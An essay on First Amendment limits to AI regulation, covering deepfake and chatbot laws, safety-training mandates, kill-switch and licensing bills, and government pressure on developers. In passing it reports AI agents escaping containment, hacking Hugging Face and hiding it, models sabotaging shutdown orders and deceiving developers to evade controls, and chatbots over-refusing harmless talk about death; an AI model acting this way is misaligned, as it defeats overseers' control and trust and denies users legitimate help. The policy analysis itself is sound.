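The state replies that xAI knows how people misuse Grok, because it counts the violations itself, and "cannot play the proverbial ostrich". But a bookseller may also know in general that some customers and publishers deal in obscene material, and *Smith* required more than general knowledge. The state's better argument is that *Smith* concerned criminal penalties and a seller of other people's books, while HF 1606 is a civil law and xAI built the software that makes the picture. Makers of dangerous products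 often have to pay for injuries even when they were not at fault.

Civil liability can still suppress speech, as the Supreme Court recognised in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), when it required public officials suing for defamation to prove more than a mistake to win damages. *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) set a weaker rule for private people, forbidding liability without fault but letting states choose a standard such as negligence. A nudification law with a similar fault requirement could penalise only developers that failed to use reasonable safeguards or ignored repeated misuse. It would be easier to defend than HF 1606, but victims would recover nothing when a careful developer's filter failed. Kosseff thinks the Eighth Circuit may settle what state of mind AI companies must have before states can hold them liable.

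### Election deepfakes

Bans on political deepfakes restrict political speech, which the First Amendment protects most strongly. Minnesota's 2023 election law has this weakness, though it is more careful than HF 1606 about fault. It requires proof that a person at least recklessly disregarded whether something was a deepfake and meant to influence an election or injure a candidate.

First Amendment Watch's *Does the First Amendment Protect Political Deepfakes?* describes the work of journalism professors Daxton Stewart and Jeremy Littau, who found strong protection for false political speech. A candidate can sue for defamation over some fakes, but a state can't ban a video just because it is false and might affect votes. Voters can often hear the other side's reply before a fake does any damage, while a reply usually comes too late for a woman in a nudified picture.

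California has already lost in court over laws of this kind. Christopher Kohls made a parody advertisement in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice criticised her candidacy. Elon Musk reposted it, Governor Gavin Newsom said such manipulation should be illegal, and Kohls sued over two new state laws. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reported that a federal judge in *Kohls v. Bonta* struck down one law and blocked the other, AB 2839. The first ruling relied on Section 230. The judge blocked AB 2839, which allowed lawsuits against people who posted deceptive election material, on free-speech grounds. In the judge's view, it covered far more than defamation, and California could have used less restrictive measures, such as replying to false videos. The law also allowed parody only with a label, which would have had to fill the screen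 in a video like Kohls's.

Kohls also challenged Minnesota's election law, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator. The Eighth Circuit ruled in February 2026 that Franson had standing to sue, according to Law360's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026). But it refused to block the law because she had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The court didn't rule on the free-speech claim. X has also challenged the law on free-speech grounds, and FindLaw describes that case as still pending but on hold.

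The earlier trial court ruling in the Kohls case shows how hard it is to build a parody exception into a filter. Goldman (2025), in *Court Denies Preliminary Injunction Against Minnesota’s Anti-“Deepfakes” Law*, points out that the state called one of Kohls's videos obvious parody, while the judge thought the version Musk had shared without a label was not. If lawyers and judges disagree about a finished video, a developer can't expect its model to get every request right. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who told Fortune he was "almost positive" the Minnesota law would fail, expects platforms to remove anything that might be a deepfake. An image generator can avoid trouble even more easily by refusing to depict politicians at all.

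### Companion chatbots and talk of suicide

A duty to refuse mostly restricts speech, because the developer can comply by having its model produce nothing. If a state also prescribes what the model says instead, it compels speech. xAI's theory that training is expression would make every required refusal compelled speech too, but a court doesn't need that theory to find that the duty is a content-based restriction.

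California's SB 243 both restricts and compels speech. It requires chatbot operators to have a protocol for keeping self-harm content out of the chatbot's answers and referring suicidal users to a crisis line. Operators must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human.

| Duty | Effect on speech | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Block nudified images | Restricts | Covers some satire and consensual pictures |
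| Block election deepfakes | Restricts | Much false political speech is protected |
| Label parody | Compels | A large label can ruin the joke |
| Prevent self-harm content | Restricts | May block lawful discussion |
| Refer users to a crisis line | Compels | Promotes someone else's service |
| Disclose that a chatbot is AI | Compels | Weak, because it is a plain fact about the product |
| Remind minors to take a break | Compels | Gives advice as well as facts |

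The notice that a chatbot is AI has the best chance of being upheld. It is short and factual, and few companies could call it controversial, so a court would probably use the lenient *Zauderer* test. The crisis referral fits that test a little less easily because, like the clinic notice in *NIFLA*, it promotes someone else's services. But the clinic notice concerned abortion, which is controversial, whereas hardly anyone disputes that a suicidal person should be able to find help. A state would also have a good case under a stricter test, since the referral appears only when someone seems to be in danger.

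A law restricting what a chatbot may say about suicide is more likely to be struck down than one requiring the referral. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court heard the case of a former nurse who had urged strangers online to kill themselves. It struck down the state's bans on advising and encouraging suicide as too broad, but upheld the ban on assisting it, even through words that enable the death. By that reasoning, a state could forbid a chatbot to give a suicidal user instructions for hanging himself. It would have more trouble forbidding all favourable discussion of assisted dying. A broader ban would be easier to defend if it applied only to children.

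SB 243 partly avoids the problem by leaving the details of the protocol to the operator, who could block instructions and encouragement but still let a student discuss *Romeo and Juliet*. The law is also more lenient about fault than HF 1606. It requires an operator to maintain a protocol, so a single bad answer isn't necessarily a breach, and the operator must remind minors to take breaks only if it knows they are minors.

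Even so, an operator could decide that ending every conversation about death was safer than trying to tell the harmless ones from the dangerous ones. Someone who mentions a parent's funeral might then get only a hotline number. A legislature could reduce that risk by protecting operators that follow a reasonable protocol from liability for individual mistakes. It could also require operators to test how often their chatbots refuse harmless conversations and how often they miss dangerous ones.

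## Could a law require safety training or safe values?

A legislature worried about dangerous AI might want more than refusals of particular requests. It could order developers to train safe behaviour into a model, or forbid them to release the model until it passes a test. Whether such a law survived would depend heavily on its wording. Suppose a legislator drafted these five clauses:

| Draft clause | What it regulates | Likely scrutiny |
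|---|---|---|
| A model must refuse detailed help with weapons that could cause mass casualties. | Answers on one subject | Strict, or close to it |
| A model must obey its operator's commands to stop and must not evade monitoring. | Mostly the system's actions | Rational basis, or intermediate if its answers change too |
| A model's answers must be truthful and politically neutral. | Answers on every subject | Strict |
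| A developer must train its models on the state's official list of values. | The developer's choices about expression | Strict, if those choices are speech |
| Nobody may release a model until tests show that its dangerous capabilities are contained. | Publication and access | Special rules for licensing, if models or their outputs are speech |

### Refusing help with weapons

The weapons clause is content-based because it applies to answers based on their subject. Mark and Scher think instructions for a bioweapon would still count as speech, and they advise drafters to prepare for strict scrutiny.

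The government's best precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Federal law forbids "material support", including training and expert advice, for foreign groups the government has listed as terrorist. The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach members of one such group, the Kurdistan Workers' Party, to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that the ban regulated conduct and affected speech only incidentally, because here the forbidden conduct consisted of communicating a message. It applied a more demanding test than *O'Brien* but still upheld the ban, 6–3. The Court reasoned that even peaceful help could free a group's other resources for violence, and it did not require the government to prove that a particular lesson would lead to an attack.

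If Congress can forbid teaching peaceful negotiation, it should also be able to forbid teaching how to make a virus more contagious. Mark and Scher add that *Holder* lets the government act against a future danger. They expect the precedent to help more with AI-assisted bioweapons than with the risk of losing control of a model, which some judges may find too abstract.

*Holder* fits chatbots less well than this suggests. The ban covered only people who knew what kind of group they were helping and worked with it or under its direction. Anyone could still speak independently in the group's favour. A developer usually doesn't know who is asking about anthrax, or why. The Court also deferred to Congress and the executive on foreign affairs, and courts might defer less to a state legislature.

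A challenger would therefore attack the breadth of "detailed help", which could cover a vaccine researcher's question about how a virus enters cells. The government could reply that narrow tailoring doesn't have to be perfect, as the Supreme Court said in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015) when it upheld a rule barring judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign money. Mark and Scher suggest modelling the law on the risk categories in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety policies, which would make it look less arbitrary.

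They also contrast a rule that blocks weapons instructions with DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that changes the subject when users ask it to criticise the Communist Party. The contrast is a good argument that the rule suppresses no opinion. It is a weaker argument for their further claim that the rule is more like a ban on conduct, because without the rule the user would still receive only text.

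The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, contains a narrower definition that the clause could borrow. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill covers "assistance not otherwise publicly available" with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, where the risk is of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. A redraft might require developers to take reasonable measures to prevent such assistance, with an exception for laboratories that the developers have verified. It would not cover information already in textbooks, and it would not punish a careful developer every time its filter failed. The drafter would still have to decide whether a model that assembles a recipe from 40 published papers has supplied anything new.

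### Obeying a command to stop

The shutdown clause is easy to defend as a safety rule unrelated to ideas, because a command to stop has the same effect whatever the model is writing or doing. The government also has some evidence that the clause is needed. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for an assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing.

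The objection most likely to succeed applies if officials give the commands. They could shut down a chatbot because they dislike its answers, which would silence its developer and cut off its users.

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, shows how a drafter might write a safety requirement. It would require a company to maintain the ability to stop a model and cut off access to it, which the company could do without changing how the model answers anything. The requirement would apply to systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company earned at least $500 million a year from them.

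The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident". One example is a model sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down. Another is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could then go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

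One provision goes further than safety requires. The company must also be able to suspend any user whom the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of violating its terms of service, and an emergency order may include such a suspension. The order would have to be proportionate to an incident that had already happened, which limits this power. But terms of service often forbid lawful speech, so an official could use it against a user for speech the government couldn't ban directly.

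A safer version would let officials issue orders only in response to dangerous actions by the system, forbid orders based on lawful outputs, and make every order expire unless a court extended it. It would also need to define the duty not to evade monitoring, because otherwise a developer couldn't tell whether omitting a step from a model's written reasoning counted as a violation.

### What an agent does and what a chatbot writes

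An AI agent uses software tools to act, such as by running code or moving money. Its commands are text, but they can take effect without anyone reading them. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), a company sold software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, and instructed them to follow its signals mechanically. A federal appeals court allowed the government to require the sellers to register. It did not treat the signals as protected speech, because customers were meant to trade on them without thinking.

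An agent that transfers $10,000 is an even clearer case, because no customer has to carry out the instruction. A state law requiring the agent to get its user's approval first would hardly raise a speech problem. A command that deletes a company's files is an action when an agent runs it, but the same command might get much more protection when a chatbot explains it to a computer security student as part of a lesson.

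The FRONTIER Act similarly distinguishes a model's help with weapons from the model's own conduct without meaningful human oversight, such as a cyberattack or an act that would be theft or extortion if a person did it.

Some actions are also expression. If a user tells an agent to email her senator, a law against sending the email restricts her speech even though the agent sends it. Training also makes action and expression harder to separate. Mark and Scher cite research in which models trained to write insecure code became more malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. Training an agent to behave safely could likewise change its answers on other subjects. A court would probably treat that change as an incidental effect under *O'Brien*, especially if the law let developers restrict the agent's tools instead of retraining it.

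### Truth and neutrality

The third clause's truthfulness requirement can't rely on a general exception for falsehoods, because the Supreme Court rejected one in *Alvarez*. The requirement would also forbid much that users want, such as invented events for a novel or the best case for a debate position that may be wrong. The neutrality requirement is even weaker. Officials would have to decide what counts as a neutral answer about abortion, and the Court rejected a similar aim in *Moody*.

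The government could argue that people rely on chatbots for facts and can't easily check the answers. That argument supports a narrower law against verifiably false claims, such as a company advertising a 2% error rate in medical answers after measuring 15%.

A legislature might also care about honesty because an agent that misreports its actions is hard to supervise. It could require agents to keep an accurate log of the files they open, the code they run and the payments they make. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report cases where a model deceives them to get round their controls and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Neither rule depends on anyone's politics, but the neutrality duty seems unlikely to survive a legal challenge as a rule for private chatbots, however it is redrafted. A government has more freedom when it buys a chatbot for its own staff.

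### Values written by the state

Developers already train models on values they choose, a practice Just Security compared to content moderation. The fourth clause would replace those values with the state's.

It is more vulnerable than Colorado's duty of care because the state would write the message itself, as in *Barnette*. If the list included "respect for tradition" or "commitment to equity", a developer that rejected that value would have to teach its product to express it on every subject where it was relevant.

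The state could cite Salib, who denies that a model's outputs are its developer's speech. But even under his approach, the state would have trouble justifying a requirement to train in values that favoured one side in politics. Governments may express their own opinions, so the state also has the obvious alternative of paying for a chatbot trained on its list of values and offering it to the public.

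The clause is more likely to be upheld if "values" means something close to existing legal duties, such as not helping users commit fraud. The state could then drop the word "values" and prohibit the conduct. It could also require each developer to write, publish and follow its own safety policy, as the FRONTIER Act would for large developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act take a related approach. Officials could still bring back their own list of values through the minimum requirements for such a policy. A legislature could reduce that risk by limiting the requirements to listed physical and security harms.

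### Permission to release a model

The fifth clause would block a release in advance instead of punishing the developer for harm afterwards. When government blocks speech this way, courts call it a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in a concurring opinion that publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people for a court to block it.

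Mark and Scher distinguish such bans on publication from licensing, which courts allow if the process has enough safeguards. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A Baltimore cinema owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, and the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the system gave him no assurance of a prompt decision by a judge. From this and later cases, Mark and Scher derive four requirements:

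- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence
- a prompt decision
- access to a court
- a burden of proof on the government

The draft clause meets none of them. It doesn't define "dangerous" or "contained", sets no deadline, provides no appeal, and makes the developer prove that its model is safe.

Whether a licensing system must include First Amendment safeguards depends on whether releasing a model is speech, which is unsettled. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, takes much the same view of weights as Mark and Scher. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the point unclear and recommends building the safeguards into any licensing system anyway. This is sensible because the safeguards would burden the government much less than having a court strike down the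 whole law.

Even if releasing a model is speech, the government might need fewer safeguards for a content-neutral licence. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court approved a permit system for large events in Chicago's parks on that basis, although it still required standards clear enough to limit officials' discretion. Mark and Scher think tests for scheming or power-seeking could count as content-neutral because the tests are meant to detect dangerous conduct. They accept that biological tests will probably involve filtering text by subject, which looks content-based.

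The government's defence is strongest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can switch off a hosted chatbot after discovering a problem, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Mark and Scher compare releasing a dangerous open model to the material support in *Holder*, because it would give violent groups a resource they lacked. Thorlin (2026) is less optimistic in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* and sees only a narrow path for federal rules on these models.

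The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a particular model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, without creating a general licensing system. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could then go to court. But the developer would have to request the hearing, which falls short of *Freedman*'s requirement that the censor either grant the licence or go to court itself.

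Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a more demanding proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would require the most powerful developers to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release. A legislature that wanted such tests could redraft the fifth clause to give the agency 30 days to test a model for listed capabilities. After that, the developer could release the model unless the agency had asked a judge to block the release.

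A licence can also raise due process problems if a developer has a legal entitlement to it. Mark and Scher advise Congress to define that entitlement and say when it begins. They worry more about slow rulemaking, because if an agency takes a year to write a rule, the models the rule was meant to cover may already be obsolete.

### Classifying research

A government might try to stop scientists from publishing dangerous training methods, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons research. Such a restriction would be much harder to defend than a release test, because a paper is clearly its authors' speech, whatever courts decide about model weights.

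The only close precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal trial judge blocked a magazine from publishing an article that supposedly explained how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order. Labelling research as secret isn't enough to stop its publication. The Pentagon Papers were classified, but the government still had to ask a court to stop newspapers from publishing them.

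Mark and Scher observed in September 2025 that the government knew what a nuclear bomb could do but had not seen AI cause comparable destruction. The Hugging Face attack gives the government more evidence to show a judge, but breaking into one company is still far less severe than the kind of disaster the judge in *Progressive* had in mind.

### Banning or pausing advanced AI

Sanders and Casar's bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would outlaw the most capable AI systems. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

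The ban would cover a system that matches or exceeds people's cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It doesn't target any opinion, and a court that viewed training as an industrial activity would need only a rational basis to uphold it. But Mark and Scher warn that if the First Amendment protects AI, an outright moratorium comes close to a classic prior restraint.

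Vagueness is probably the more serious problem, because courts require more precision in criminal laws. Chatbots already outperform most people at many written tasks but fail at some that a child can do. A developer who could go to prison needs to know which tasks count, which humans the system is compared with and what "easily" means. The sponsors could reduce the uncertainty by having the agency publish tests in advance and limiting prison to developers that knowingly trained a system to exceed the tests' thresholds.

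The pause has a different weakness, because it would last until the government set up its agency. A fixed end date would help. The bill would also require the agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and an owner might demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment. The government could cite *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), in which the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down cedar trees that spread disease to apple orchards and did not require the state to pay for the trees themselves.

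### Would a win for xAI defeat safety laws too?

If a court agreed with xAI that any duty to alter training compels speech, the ruling would also cover safety training. Developers use the same fine-tuning and rewards to reduce bias and to teach a model to refuse questions about nerve agents. Barthold's argument about editorial choices leads to the same result. A July 2024 Lawfare essay went further, arguing that language models are themselves a form of "pure speech" and that laws regulating them should face strict scrutiny. On this reasoning, a company that wanted its chatbot to refuse almost nothing would have the same right to resist a safety mandate as another company would have to resist a debiasing mandate.

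On the opposite view, a law can pass strict scrutiny. Colorado would struggle to show that existing discrimination laws were inadequate, but a government trying to prevent an epidemic has a stronger interest and can forbid a much smaller set of answers. A court might also rule for xAI on a ground that wouldn't apply to a weapons law, such as the diversity exception or equal protection. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* uses reasoning similar to Salib's to argue that strict scrutiny wouldn't apply in many cases, though it doesn't claim that every AI law would therefore be valid.

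The answer seems to be yes for a narrow weapons rule and for a shutdown requirement. A state list of values was already legally vulnerable, and a broad win for xAI would probably lead courts to strike it down.

Even if xAI lost, courts could still strike down safety laws. A court could uphold a duty to remove bias because a biased score forms part of an illegal refusal to hire. Instructions for growing a pathogen don't become part of a crime unless somebody uses them or intends to, so a law on weapons instructions would need a separate justification.

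### Conditions on government contracts

Even if a government can't require every chatbot to be neutral, it may be able to buy only neutral ones. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the federal government bar family-planning clinics from counselling patients about abortion within a programme it funded. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), it struck down a rule requiring groups that received federal money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The second rule was unconstitutional because it controlled what the groups said outside the programme, with their own money.

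President Trump's order on "woke AI" is easiest to defend where it concerns only the product that federal employees use. An agency could require its version of Grok to summarise both sides of a dispute about policing, but it would have much more trouble requiring the same of the version xAI sells to the public. If a developer trains a single set of weights for all customers and can meet the contract only by changing those weights, it might feel forced to change the public version too.

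The GSA's October clause makes that less likely, because it requires only reasonable efforts, and a vendor might comply by adding a system prompt for federal users only. The government's right to suspend a model over "unsolicited ideological content" is more troubling, because officials could use it against opinions they dislike and overlook other opinions.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department concerned limits that the company wanted to keep on military use of Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the department wanted to use Claude for every lawful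 purpose. In February 2026, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which let the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers, and the courts disagreed about the result:

- In August, a federal judge in California ruled against one designation and called it "unlawful retaliation", as reported by Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. She found that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising its views on AI.
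- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block authorised national-security work.

Anthropic said after the second ruling that it was considering further review.

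The government doesn't have to buy a model whose limits it dislikes. But in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that government generally can't end a contract to punish the contractor for speaking on public issues. The two rulings on Anthropic show how hard it can be to separate concerns about a product from retaliation for speech. A general might reasonably worry that a supplier could retrain a model to refuse an order, while the officials who announce the ban might also be angry about the supplier's public statements.

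The dispute also shows how a contract can discourage safety training. A developer that hopes to sell to the military may now hesitate to train a model to refuse requests, even though no law forbids doing so.

### Pressure without a law

Officials can also try to change a model by making threats. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because it supported gun rights. She allegedly told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would overlook unrelated violations if they cooperated. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Officials may try to persuade private companies but can't coerce them in order to punish or suppress speech.

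To decide whether an official persuaded a company or coerced it, judges look at the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned bad consequences. A senator who writes an angry letter about a chatbot's answers on immigration is probably persuading. A regulator who brings up the same answers while deciding on the company's export licence is much closer to coercion.

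A developer pressured by an official may be unable to recover damages. In 2025, after the NRA's case returned to the appeals court, the court held that Vullo was immune from damages. A developer would do better to seek an injunction while the pressure continued. It would also have to show that the official was targeting its speech. A request to delay a model because it can break into banks concerns the model's capabilities rather than the developer's speech.

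### Federal access before release

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), which set up a "voluntary framework" for government review of the most capable models. The order provides for federal access up to 30 days before release and expressly creates no licensing requirement. Just Security argues that the president couldn't have imposed one by order without authority from a statute.

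Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but in effect it removed both models from public use entirely until 1 July. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress (CAP), OpenAI then gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely after officials approved. CAP regards the scheme as voluntary "in name only".

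Export controls have a basis in statute, which answers part of the objection. But export law exempts most of these decisions from the ordinary rules on court review, so they lack several of the safeguards in *Freedman*. The encryption licences in *Bernstein* had the same problem. If a court decided that access to a model was protected speech, the June controls would be hard to defend as a licensing system. If it decided that the controls were about hacking ability and not about anything a model might express, the government would probably defeat the speech claim.

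The risk would be greater if officials began asking for changes to a model's opinions. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration that can hold up a developer's revenue can extract concessions, including on speech. *Vullo* would forbid such a demand, but someone would have to prove that officials had made it. The government finished its framework for testing AI models in August but hadn't published it when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, officials declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

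The government's AI testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, is supposed to be independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on 8 November that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A statute like the FRONTIER Act would at least require written reasons and let a developer go to court. Under the present scheme, a developer that wants quick approval for its next model has little reason to sue, so judges may get few chances to rule on the scheme.
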